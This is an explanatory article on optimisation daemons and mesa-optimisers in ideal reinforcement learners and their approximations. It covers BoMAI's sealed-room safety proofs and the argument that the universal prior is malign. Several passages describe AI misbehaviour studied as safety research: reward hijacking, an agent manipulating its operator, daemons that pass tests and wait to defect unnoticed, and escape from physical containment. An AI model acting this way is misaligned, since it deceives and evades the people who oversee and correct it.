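# Optimisation daemons in approximations of an ideal reinforcement learner

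## The ideal learner, its approximations and the problem of daemons

A reinforcement learner is a program that picks actions, receives an observation and a numerical reward after each one, and learns to increase its total reward. Ideal reinforcement learners exist only as mathematics. They have no limit on computation, so they weigh every candidate explanation of their experience exactly and examine every possible plan. This exactness lets theorists prove results about them, including results about safety. A real computer can run only an approximation, which replaces each exact step with a search that needs less computation, and a proof about the ideal agent does not necessarily hold for the approximation. The best-known worry about this difference concerns optimisation daemons, which are optimisers that arise inside a system under optimisation pressure and pursue goals its designers did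 not choose.

### Finding a model, then making a plan

Such an agent works in two steps. The first is model identification, in which the agent uses its experience to select or weight world-models. A world-model is a program or probability distribution that predicts observations and rewards from past events and the agent's actions. The second step is planning, in which the agent uses a world-model to choose actions with high expected reward.

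Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, write both steps in their standard Bayesian form. The agent begins with a class of world-models and gives each model $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$, with all the weights summing to one. After a history $h$ of actions, observations and rewards, Bayes' rule yields the new weight:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)}$$

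Here $P_\nu(h)$ is the probability that model $\nu$ assigns to the observations and rewards in $h$, given the actions. A model that gave high probability to what happened gains weight at the expense of the others. For planning, the agent considers policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The value of a policy $\pi$ at step $j$ of an episode of $m$ steps is the total reward that the model predicts for the rest of the episode:

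$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{j'} \;\Big|\; h\Big]$$

The agent then follows the policy with the highest value.

In a simple example, an agent faces a machine with two buttons, left and right. Each press is a separate episode and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent has two world-models.

| World-model | Chance of reward, left | Chance of reward, right | Prior weight | Weight after one failure on left | Weight after two |
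|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Suppose the agent plans with the single most probable model, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model. At first this is A, under which the left button is better, so the agent presses left. It gets no reward. This outcome had probability 0.4 under A and 0.9 under B. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0.32 and 0.18, and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.64 and 0.36. A is still more probable, so the agent presses left again. After a second failure, B becomes more probable than A and the agent switches to the right button.

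An agent that averaged over both models would have pressed right from the start. Under the prior weights, the average chance of reward is 0.50 for left (0.80 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.1) and 0.58 for right (0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9). Using only the most probable model instead of a weighted average therefore changes behaviour even when all the arithmetic is exact. The MAP agent finally presses right because B puts the chance of reward there at 0.9, a number that no observation has yet tested. Experience corrects a model's predictions about the actions the agent takes, but it corrects predictions about other actions only indirectly, if at all.

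### AIXI and the cost of exactness

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this scheme to every world-model that a computer could run. At time $t$, with a horizon at time $m$, it takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where each $e$ is a percept, meaning an observation together with its reward $r$. The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, and the last sum runs over all programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which halves with each extra bit; this is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. Programs that contradict the record so far drop out of the sum, and that is all the Bayesian updating the formula needs. The alternating maxima and sums to the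 left are the planning step, known as expectimax: average over what the world might do, take the best action, and repeat back from the horizon to the present.

No computer can carry out the first step, even in principle. To find the total weight of the programs that fit the record, one has to know which programs ever produce it. Some programs run for ever without printing the next percept, and by Turing's halting theorem no general procedure can identify them all. One can raise the running total by running more programs for longer, but one never learns how much weight is still missing.

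Given a computable model and a finite horizon, planning by expectimax is a finite calculation, but it quickly becomes impractical because the tree of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and two possible percepts, each step multiplies the number of branches by four, so there are about a trillion branches after twenty steps and about $10^{30}$ after fifty.

AIXI also has a safety problem unrelated to computation. Cohen and colleagues describe how it eventually hijacks its reward, seizing control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. They propose BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an ideal agent that is sealed in a room with a human operator and maximises only the reward of the current episode. They prove, under stated assumptions, that in the limit BoMAI loses any incentive to affect the outside world. BoMAI plans with the MAP model,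 whereas AIXI plans with the whole weighted mixture, but both of BoMAI's steps remain exact, and they call it "not remotely tractable". They hope that later designers will build its safety features into tractable agents, "with proper analysis and justification".

### What a daemon is, and where the word came from

Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article on a reference site that covered AI alignment, starts by observing that a system under heavy optimisation pressure can itself become an optimiser. Its example is natural selection, which acted on DNA for a very long time until, in one lineage, the DNA came to specify brains that could set goals and plan for them. Selection favoured these brains because their goals at first matched reproductive fitness well. Then humans began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly, and their goals diverged from the spread of their genes. The article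 calls humans daemons of natural selection. It applies the word to crystallised optimisers in general, and especially to powerful or misaligned ones, so its usage is a little wider than that of most later writers.

Arbital also lists four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever anything applies optimisation pressure:

- the pressure is reliably too weak to create a daemon;
- the space of possible solutions is too restricted to contain one;
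- the AI understands the problem well enough to avoid building outside reasoners;
- any reasoner it does build shares all of its goals and safety properties.

An agent that searches exactly through all computable world-models meets neither of the first two conditions, because its search is as strong as possible and its search space contains every program.

LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces the idea to a message that Wei Dai sent to SL4, an early mailing list on superhuman AI, on 31 December 2003. Dai later republished the message with comments as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. The message, which does not use the word "daemon", asked why people are not faithful servants of their genes. Dai argued that genes had two safeguards, hardwired desires and a set of mutually supporting beliefs learned in childhood, but that birth control got round the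 desires and the accelerating spread of ideas after the printing press eroded the beliefs. He expected a superintelligence to get round hardwired constraints just as easily. By Dai's account, hardly anyone noticed the message, and he thinks that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) probably reinvented the idea around 2016. LessWrong Wiki says the Arbital article probably dates from 2016 too. It also lists two February 2017 posts by Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, including "Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?"

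Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, applied the idea to prediction in *Open question* (2018). If someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then relies on it for the future, the search may turn up a reasoner with its own aims, which predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive the search. Once conditions change, it may give whatever "predictions" serve its aims. In the comments on the same post, Christiano distinguishes two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon directly pursues something that led to good performance during training, as humans pursue tasty food. A downstream daemon pursues something else entirely and performs well as a means to it. He thought upstream daemons were much more likely and much easier to deal with, since testing over a wider range of situations can expose them. A downstream daemon has a reason to pass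 the tests and wait for a chance to defect unnoticed.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the newer term, "mesa-optimiser", in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019). They define an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it is not an optimiser, although its designer was. When a training process (the base optimiser) produces a learned model that is itself an optimiser, they call that model a mesa-optimiser and its goal the mesa-objective. In a footnote, they write that they hope to replace the term "optimization daemon" because it grew out of discussions of humans and evolution and has anthropomorphic connotations.

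"Daemon" and "mesa-optimiser" do not quite mean the same thing. A mesa-optimiser may have exactly the objective its designers wanted, in which case nobody would call it a daemon. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a mesa-optimiser is the whole learned model, not a small agent that emerges inside it, whereas in Arbital's article a daemon arises within an internal system and takes it over. Both accounts share the worry that a system's learned objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nothing in training separates the two. The inner alignment problem, as they call it, is to close the gap between the training objective and the mesa-objective.

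Hubinger and colleagues offer the human case as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", but do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. It also differs from the ideal agent in how much computation is available. In the comments on *Open question*, Dai suggests that evolution produced daemons because of too little computation. On his account, a human brain could not have worked out a good policy from the bare goal of maximising fitness, so evolution gave it useful subgoals instead. Christiano attributes the daemons he expects in Solomonoff's method of prediction to "too much compute". If both are right, a practical approximation of an ideal agent could develop daemons from either too little computation or too much.

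### Attack surface

In an online discussion of daemons, one participant proposed thinking of them as computer security thinks of attack surfaces, the points at which an outsider can get something into a system. A standard example is code injection, as when a visitor types a database command into the name field of a web form and a carelessly written program executes it. He argued that code injection has no deep theory, only a cluster of known vulnerabilities and a set of good practices against them, and that a firm advertising its software as immune mainly discourages people from looking for new holes. He wanted researchers to treat "daemon" as a prompt for finding faults in particular designs, and to collect concrete cases first and leave proofs until last. The reply was that Solomonoff's method already provides one clear case, and that if any learning algorithm might plausibly contain daemons,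 it is natural to ask for one that does not.

For a reinforcement learner, the attack surface is the set of points at which a daemon could influence what the agent believes or does. In the example with two buttons, B's untested figure for the right button is one such point, because it decided the agent's action. An exact planner adds no such points, because it is a fixed calculation whose output depends on the model it is given. Replacing it with a learned rule of thumb for choosing which futures to consider adds a second component that was shaped by a search and can steer the agent. Approximation can also shrink the surface, since a weak search over a narrow class of models may satisfy one of Arbital's first two conditions where the ideal agent satisfies neither. The analogy with security is loose in one respect, because the agent's own search would have to produce the attacker, whereas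 a website's attackers exist before it does.

### Cohen's remark of 2019

Michael Cohen raised the matter himself in a 2019 forum discussion of BoMAI. He was replying to Christiano, who was at that point concerned with usefulness rather than safety. Christiano had asked why someone with a model of physics good enough to simulate the operator wouldn't simulate a human and let the simulation think for a long time, which seemed to him both safer and more useful. Cohen answered that BoMAI should become vastly superhuman because it approaches ideal Bayesian reasoning, and that it would get there with little computation because the version of the prior he was using at the time favoured fast, rough models early on.

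Christiano then estimated how much computation the algorithm needs. It picks the best of an exponentially large set of action sequences, so it evaluates its model about $2^{n}$ times for an episode of length $n$. He bet that the result would not be smarter than a group of $2^{n}$ humans, who could always match it by running the same brute-force search and would probably find a better method. He also held that anyone who analyses safety in the limit should analyse competitiveness in the limit as well, because if an agent becomes safe only by using far too much computation to be competitive, the limit is a poor guide to what happens before it.

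In response, Cohen acknowledged that he had not solved the problem of tractable general intelligence. He said expectimax planning would naturally be replaced by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a limited number of futures and concentrates on the promising ones, or by some better method. He also had an idea for a more tractable way to identify the MAP model, which he offered to send privately. But each replacement would need checking in case it destroyed the agent's benignity, which he thought would most likely happen through "a new attack surface for optimization daemons". Benignity was his term at the time for having no instrumental goals in the outside world; the term in the published paper is unambitiousness. He was content to defer that research, so he had defined BoMAI with exhaustive planning.

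Cohen offered the remark as a conjecture, in parentheses, and gave no example of a daemon that would enter this way. Christiano did not dispute it. Elsewhere in the discussion, he asked whether inner alignment, if it proves hard for systems trained to act, would become much easier for systems trained only to predict, as BoMAI's world-models are. He would bet against that at even odds, but not at one to two. On planning, he said he would be inclined to treat the approximation explicitly, by assuming some property that a practical planning algorithm can have and then showing how to use any algorithm with that property. He added that safety in the limit is easier to get than Cohen suggested, provided one assumes, as such proofs implicitly do, that nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time.

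## What was proved about one ideal agent, and which steps need exact computation

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter give the fullest account of BoMAI in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). Besides the safety result, they prove that in the limit BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human would in its place. The reward result depends only on the algorithm, while the safety result also depends on the room that holds the computer and on the prior weights of the world-models.

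### The room and the episode

At each step, BoMAI displays text on a screen in the sealed room, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts at most $m$ steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it.

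BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator after he has left, and by then it has received all the rewards it was working for. An agent that understood this would gain nothing by seeking power outside, so it would be unambitious. Cohen and colleagues include the operator because some tasks, such as producing a promising research proposal, need a human judge, and they do not count him as a safeguard.

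The argument requires a room that lets no information out. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and explosives destroy the apparatus if air leaks into a vacuum. They think a nation or a large company could easily afford it. Michael Cohen presented the first draft of the work in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). One commenter on the post would not have trusted such a box with a superintelligent system, because an undiscovered physical channel might still provide a way out.

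Unambitiousness also guarantees less than safety in the ordinary sense. BoMAI is rewarded for any answer that convinces the operator, whether or not it is correct. In the forum discussion, Wei Dai pointed out that the agent would manipulate the operator if that earned more reward, and that the operator might then carry harmful ideas outside even though the agent had not aimed for this. Cohen accepted that the proof does not rule out harm to the operator. He was less worried about the wider world, since the agent has no reason to aim for effects there.

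### Inference, planning and the mentor

At the start of each episode, BoMAI selects its maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, $\hat\nu$, and follows the best policy under that model until the episode ends. Both are exact maxima, the model over the whole class and the policy over all policies.

In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. BoMAI keeps a second set of weights, over the policies that the mentor might be following, and works out how much it expects to learn from an episode under the mentor's control:

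$$\mathrm{IG}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{h'}\Big[\sum_{\nu,\pi} w(\nu,\pi \mid h')\,\log\frac{w(\nu,\pi \mid h')}{w(\nu,\pi \mid h)}\Big]$$

Here $h'$ is the history after such an episode, and the sum measures how far the weights move. The mentor takes over with probability $\min\{1, \eta\,\mathrm{IG}(h)\}$, where the designers choose the constant $\eta$.

For example, suppose the agent with the two-button machine already knows that the mentor presses right. If model A has a weight of 0.80 and model B 0.20, the expected gain from one press is about 0.061 (using natural logarithms), so with $\eta = 5$ the mentor takes over with probability 0.30. Once B has a weight of 0.99, the expected gain falls to about 0.005 and the probability to 0.025.

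A human fills this role because automatic exploration is dangerous. Cohen told a commenter that, under the alternatives he had considered, the agent would be insatiably curious and would have to try killing everyone to check whether that yields reward.

### The reward result

The proof first assumes Prior Support, which means that the true environment $\mu$ is one of the world-models, with positive prior weight, and the mentor's true policy $\pi^h$ is one of the candidate policies. To satisfy this assumption, the designers might have to include every computable function in both classes. Cohen and colleagues attribute BoMAI's extreme intractability to this assumption, because the agent has to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

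They first show that the mentor takes over less and less. If $p_i$ is the probability that he controls episode $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i} p_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty. By definition, exploring yields an expected gain of at least $p_i/\eta$, and it happens with probability $p_i$, so each episode brings an expected gain of at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The total cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, which is finite. Hence $p_i$ goes to zero.

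The next step in the proof is to show that the MAP model becomes accurate about what follows from the mentor's actions. If it kept making errors of some fixed size, watching the mentor would remain informative and $p_i$ could not go to zero. This step requires the MAP model to have at least as much weight as $\mu$, because a model with hardly any weight could be badly wrong without adding noticeably to the expected gain. For BoMAI's own actions, accuracy follows from Hutter's 2009 theorem that a MAP model's predictions converge on the truth whenever the truth has positive prior weight.

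The human-level intelligence theorem then takes one line. Write $\pi^*$ for the policy that BoMAI plans. In the limit,

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\mu} \;\approx\; V^{\pi^*}_{\hat\nu} \;\ge\; V^{\pi^h}_{\hat\nu} \;\approx\; V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}$$

The two approximate equalities come from accuracy, and the inequality in the middle holds because $\pi^*$ is the best policy under $\hat\nu$. For any given margin, BoMAI therefore falls short of the mentor by more than that margin only finitely many times. "Human-level" means the level of this particular mentor. Cohen expects vastly superhuman performance, but the theorem does not establish this, and he and his co-authors label it speculation.

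### Why the prior penalises memory

BoMAI could predict the effects of its own actions accurately and still be ambitious. The computer stores rewards in its memory, so one world-model could treat the reward as the number the operator enters, while another treats it as the number in memory a year later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have made the same predictions, and the choice between them has to come from the prior rather than from experience. Under the second model, BoMAI could raise its reward by tricking the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later overwrites the stored number. An agent that planned with this model would therefore have ambitions in the outside world, even though in reality they could not raise its reward.

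BoMAI's world-models are Turing machines, the simple abstract computers of computability theory. Each reads actions and random bits from two tapes and writes observations and rewards on a third. It has two more tapes for its working, one with $\ell$ cells and one without limit, and it alternates between two phases:

- During an episode the machine can read actions and write output, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape, so its working has to fit into the $\ell$ cells.
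- Between episodes it can use the unlimited tape for as long as it likes, but it cannot write output.

In the 2021 version, a model's prior weight is

$$w(\nu) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\;\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S}, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

where $S$ is the number of the machine's internal states and $N_S$ the number of machines with that many states. The first factor favours simple machines. The second multiplies the weight by $\beta$ for each cell of memory available during an episode. The term $\log_2 S$ is there because a machine with twice as many states can hold one more bit. The prior of the 2019 paper penalised only tape cells, so a model could keep extra information in its states without paying $\beta$ for it.

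This penalty favours models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Tracking outside events as they happen uses some of the scarce cells, but it is unnecessary because nothing from outside reaches the room before the door opens, and a model can compute those events between episodes without penalty. The tampering model has to predict later outside events during the episode, because the rewards it outputs depend on them. If this takes 20 extra cells, the penalty cuts the model's prior weight by a factor of about a million at $\beta = 1/2$, and by $10^{20}$ at $\beta = 1/10$.

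### The Space Requirements assumption

To turn this into a theorem, Cohen and colleagues define what it means for a black-box program to model something. A world-model models a real-world feature, such as the number the operator enters, if its rewards have the same probability distribution as that feature under every possible sequence of actions. It is benign if the feature does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions affect. The model based on the operator's entry is benign. The tampering model is not, and neither is a program whose rewards match nothing recognisable. Cohen and colleagues admit that making the notion of a feature mathematically precise would be an enormous project, but they argue that the proof only requires this to be possible in principle.

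The Space Requirements assumption is that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every model that is accurate on-policy but not benign uses more memory during episodes than the true model $\mu$. A model is accurate on-policy if its probabilities for every future event, given how the agent in fact acts, are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. The intuition is that any accurate model has to represent the room, and a model whose rewards depend on the outside world also has to represent some of that world.

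A commenter on the first draft described a harder case than the tampering model. A world-model containing an optimiser with its own goals could predict rewards correctly for the mentor's actions and for one other action that the optimiser favoured, but predict falsely low rewards for everything else. BoMAI would take the favoured action, receive the predicted reward, and never discover that the other predictions were false. Cohen replied that if the optimiser chose the action for its effects on the outside world, the model's rewards would depend on outside events, so the corresponding assumption in that draft would exclude the model. If the optimiser chose on other grounds, he argued, the model would be benign.

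That reply works only if choosing actions for their outside effects takes more computing resources than predicting rewards honestly. The commenter thought it might take fewer, since the model would not have to simulate the actions it rejected. Such a saving could conceivably matter in the first draft, where the prior penalised computing time. It should matter less now that the prior penalises memory, because the model still needs enough cells for the actions it does simulate. But nobody has shown that choosing actions for their outside effects always takes more resources, and the theorem assumes that it does.

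### The Eventual Benignity theorem and its proof

The safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\big[\text{from some episode on, } \hat\nu \text{ is always benign}\big] = 1$$

However small a risk of failure the designers are willing to accept, some value of $\beta$ achieves it. They have to fix that value before the agent starts. The proof has four steps.

1. The selected model becomes accurate on-policy. This is Hutter's 2009 theorem again. With probability 1, the MAP model's predictions eventually stay within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.
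2. The selected model uses no more space than $\mu$. Treat all the models that use more space as one big mixture. As $\beta$ shrinks, the mixture's prior weight becomes as small as one likes relative to that of $\mu$. Evidence that $\mu$ itself generates rarely favours a rival strongly: the chance that the mixture assigns the history at least $c$ times the probability that $\mu$ does, infinitely often, is at most $1/c$. So if $\mu$ starts with over a thousand times the weight of all the larger models together, the chance that BoMAI goes on selecting larger models for ever is below one in a thousand.
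3. Accurate models that are not benign use more space than $\mu$. This is the Space Requirements assumption.
4. Suppose BoMAI selects a non-benign model after the first two steps have taken effect. By step 1 the model is accurate, so by step 3 it uses more space than $\mu$, which contradicts step 2. From then on, every selected model is benign.

Cohen and colleagues add that an agent that plans with a benign model is unambitious, because in such a model no plan can raise the episode's reward by affecting the outside world.

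A smaller $\beta$ weakens the guarantee that the mentor soon becomes unnecessary. It reduces the prior weight of $\mu$ along with that of the larger models, because $\mu$ needs memory too. If $\mu$ needs a thousand bits, halving $\beta$ divides its weight by about $2^{1000}$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The bound on exploration has $w(\mu)$ in its denominator, so it grows as this weight shrinks.

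### Evidence for the space assumption

Cohen and colleagues tested a much looser claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, as it stood on 3 September 2019. For each environment, they looked at the agents that scored above the median and used a neural network, and picked the one whose widest hidden layer was narrowest. They used that width as a proxy for memory and the number of variables in the environment's state as a proxy for its size. They left out environments where the agent sees raw pixels.

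Ten environments remained. The widths were between 8 and 24 in the three smallest, which had two to four state variables, and between 64 and 128 in the five with six to eleven variables. The two largest, both two-legged walking tasks with 24 variables, had widths of 400 and 1,600.

The trend is clear but is weak evidence for the assumption. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, offer it mainly to show that the assumption can be tested, and write that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". They would have preferred to compare environments of which one strictly contains the other, but found no such data. The networks are also used for acting well, which is a different task from predicting observations and rewards. Their designers picked the widths by hand, with no particular reason to minimise them. The two walking tasks have the same number of variables, yet one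 network is four times as wide as the other. A general trend also could not support a claim about every accurate non-benign model, because a single compact exception might be enough to defeat the proof.

### The assumptions of the first draft

The first draft rested on four assumptions, the first being Prior Support. The draft used a prior that penalised the number of computation steps per episode, and a room with an "amnesia antechamber" that could erase the operator's memory of the episode as he left. A model that computed later events in advance would sometimes wrongly compute what happened if he remembered, or if he forgot. Assumption 2, Useless Computation, was that this wasted time.

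Assumption 3 was first called Natural Prior and later No Grue. Nelson Goodman coined "grue" for things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, yet nobody expects the next one to be blue. The assumption required the prior to be based on a universal computer on which such contrived hypotheses have longer descriptions than natural ones. Cohen relied on it to exclude models that predict well for a time and then turn against the agent. One commenter doubted that such a computer exists, and Cohen proposed one that first translates each program's description into English.

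According to the comments, Assumption 4 linked an accurate model's rewards, on the actions taken, to some real-world feature that a short English sentence could identify. Cohen confirmed that the assumption did not exclude the tampering model.

Paul Christiano found that the prior penalised the time spent running a world-model but not the time spent constructing the model's description, so a short program could compute a huge table of predictions in advance and escape the penalty until an extremely late episode. Cohen revised the prior in May 2019 and replaced it in the published version. In a February 2020 note, he wrote that the new prior made Useless Computation and No Grue obsolete and the antechamber unnecessary.

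The note gives no reason for dropping Assumption 4, but the published definitions suggest one. A model whose rewards match no recognisable feature now counts as non-benign, so the published proof, which has fewer assumptions than the draft, relies on the Space Requirements assumption to exclude both that model and the tampering model.

### Before the limit

The safety result is asymptotic. It guarantees that the selected model is always benign after some episode, but gives no bound on when that episode comes. In the forum discussion, Dai asked for a bound and observed that a single bad episode before then could be disastrous.

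Christiano doubted that the theorem needed the machinery against tampering. Whenever BoMAI acts on a model's false prediction about tampering, that model loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times, so the agent would eventually stop even without precautions. Cohen answered that this would be trial and error with unsafe policies, whereas his proof shows that predictions become benign even for actions the agent has never tried. That is an advantage, but the theorem as stated does not capture it, because it also allows any finite number of bad episodes. Christiano also suspected that many things besides memory could cause similar trouble.

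Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, in the earlier period, the agent will soon learn that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, and that the mentor can teach it this through repetition. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. They call this argument "hand-waving". It is convincing against an agent that simply expects more reward after leaving the room. It does not help against the tampering model, which also predicts zeros once the door opens and differs only in what it predicts may happen to the stored numbers later.

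The prior offers better protection here. By Ville's inequality, a standard result on likelihood ratios, the bound in step 2 of the proof also covers the agent's whole life, so with a small enough $\beta$, BoMAI will probably never select a model larger than $\mu$, even at the start. The delay comes from step 1, because accuracy takes time. Until then, the danger comes from non-benign models no larger than $\mu$ that experience has not yet shown to be inaccurate, including any that would let an outside party control the agent.

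### Where the proofs need exactness

| Step | What has to be exact | Where the proofs use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | The true environment is among the world-models and has positive weight | Both results; step 1 needs its positive weight, and step 2 compares all larger models with it |
| Information gain | BoMAI calculates the expected gain over all pairs of world-model and mentor policy | The reward result, to make the model accurate about the mentor's actions |
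| Model identification | The selected model has the highest weight of all | Both results; it ensures that the selected model is accurate and no larger than the true one |
| Planning | The selected policy has the highest expected reward under the selected model | The reward result, and the inference from a benign model to an unambitious agent |

The proofs depend less on exact planning than on exact inference. The reward result needs only a plan that does at least as well as the mentor's policy under the selected model, which is a much weaker requirement than finding the best possible plan. The Eventual Benignity theorem does not need good planning, because its first two steps hold for any policy the agent might follow. Planning matters for safety only in the final inference, which requires that only reward under the model determines the agent's actions.

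Model identification has no such leeway, because both of its uses in the safety proof rely on the selected model never weighing less than $\mu$. If a search returns a lighter model, the proof no longer guarantees that the model is accurate or small, and the argument for benignity requires both properties.

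## Whether exact Bayesian inference already admits daemons

Approximation can introduce daemons only if the exact agent has none. BoMAI's safety theorem suggests that exact inference can be free of them, but the theorem holds only in the limit and relies on the Space Requirements assumption. AIXI seems less likely to be free of daemons. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that they control much of the universal prior, which AIXI uses. Later writers call such a prior malign. Christiano thought that when someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, programs containing agents with their own goals probably have the largest share of the weight. Two years later, in *Open question*, he was still "pretty convinced" that the problem is real.

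### How a short program can contain a daemon

Christiano imagines that in 2020 someone records bits from a camera, uses the universal prior to predict the next bits, and bases economically important decisions on the predictions. One program that fits the record simulates our universe and outputs the simulated camera's bits. The laws of physics may take few bits to state, but the program also has to specify where the camera is, when the recording happens and how the camera's physical state translates into bits.

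Another program simulates a different universe. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can run universes rich enough for life, and that life, given enough time, will control most of such a universe. The program also needs an output rule, such as reading one cell at regular intervals. The inhabitants cannot see this rule, but if they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that programs simulating them carry weight in somebody's universal prior. They can then work out which output rules are shortest and control the places those rules would read.

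Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which restates and extends Christiano's argument, describes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a bit every hour, which is 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. By moving iron, we could choose what that program predicts for anyone who runs it.

The inhabitants use this control to imitate the data that people in another world are feeding to a predictor. While the imitation is accurate, the program keeps its weight. When the inhabitants want to influence a decision, they change the output. One objection is that a program that predicts well and then manipulates a decision must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the inhabitants devise the plan themselves, so the program has to describe only their universe and the output rule.

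### Counting the bits

Under the universal prior, shortening a program by $k$ bits multiplies its weight by $2^k$. In the example below, all the totals are invented, and the last two bit counts for the indirect program are probabilities converted into bits.

| What has to be fixed | Direct program | Program that simulates another universe |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting conditions | 150 | 120 |
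| Where and how to read the output | 350 | 30 |
| The inhabitants attempt this at all (1 chance in 1,000) | 0 | 10 |
| They imitate this camera and not another source | 0 | 310 |
| Total | 500 | 470 |

The indirect program is 30 bits shorter, so it has about a billion times the weight. This advantage depends on the 310-bit figure. If the inhabitants spread their efforts over all possible sources as widely as direct programs do, hitting this camera would take 350 bits for them too. The indirect program would then be 510 bits long and have about a thousandth of the direct program's weight.

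The saving of 40 bits comes from what Christiano calls the anthropic update. The inhabitants gain nothing by imitating data that nobody uses, so they concentrate on people who use a version of the universal prior in which the inhabitants' universe is simple, and on the important decisions those people make. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. The first fraction contributes 20 to 30 bits and the second contributes 10, which together multiply the inhabitants' weight by between a billion and a trillion. More data will not necessarily reduce their weight because, as Christiano points out, no predictor can beat the true distribution of the data when averaged over all important uses of the prior, and the inhabitants are trying to match that distribution.

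Xu also estimates the size of such a universe using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for the output rule to the shortest version, which gives a total of perhaps 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The figure for the starting pattern is the least well supported. Eight bytes can hold any pattern in an 8-by-8 square, but nobody has shown that such a pattern leads to intelligent life. Xu compares the total with about a million bytes of information in the observations that would come before an important decision. That much information leaves room for complicated explanations, but the direct program has the same room, so only the difference in length between the two programs matters.

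### Whether the inhabitants could control the output

Xu answers several practical objections. Inhabitants appear late in a universe's history, when the simplest output rules may already have produced much uncontrolled output, but the direct program also has to start reading at a particular late moment. Simulating other worlds to learn how they use the prior would take a lot of resources, but the inhabitants could spread the work over many targets. Civilisations with opposing goals might cancel each other out, though Xu suggests that for any one decision a single simple universe may have most of the influence, or that a hundred equal rivals might each act with a probability of 1%.

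*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the inhabitants can learn nothing about the output rule, because the machine never reads its output tape and so nothing on that tape affects their universe. Suppose the machine has ten internal states and three other tapes with binary symbols. It can then be in 80 situations, and in each it may write 0, 1 or nothing. Even inhabitants who know everything else about the machine are left with $3^{80}$ equally likely output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which they can't reduce however intelligent they are. The response also argues that if their predictions have been good so far, their safest course is to change nothing. Few of them would support a deliberate error, since it might end the simulation.

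Christiano replied with a story in which our civilisation finds that its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states and devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to influencing whoever might be running it. If the probability that people act this way were only 1%, the penalty would be about 7 bits. They would run unprecedented high-energy experiments, arrange matter in star-sized clumps and build vast numbers of cameras, all to broadcast the same message, and they would never learn whether any of it worked. He accepts that they cannot know the output rule, but they can ignore rules that nobody could influence and target many of the others at once. The data from an ordinary camera is also unlikely to be a machine's output, and the camera's builders did nothing to make it more likely.

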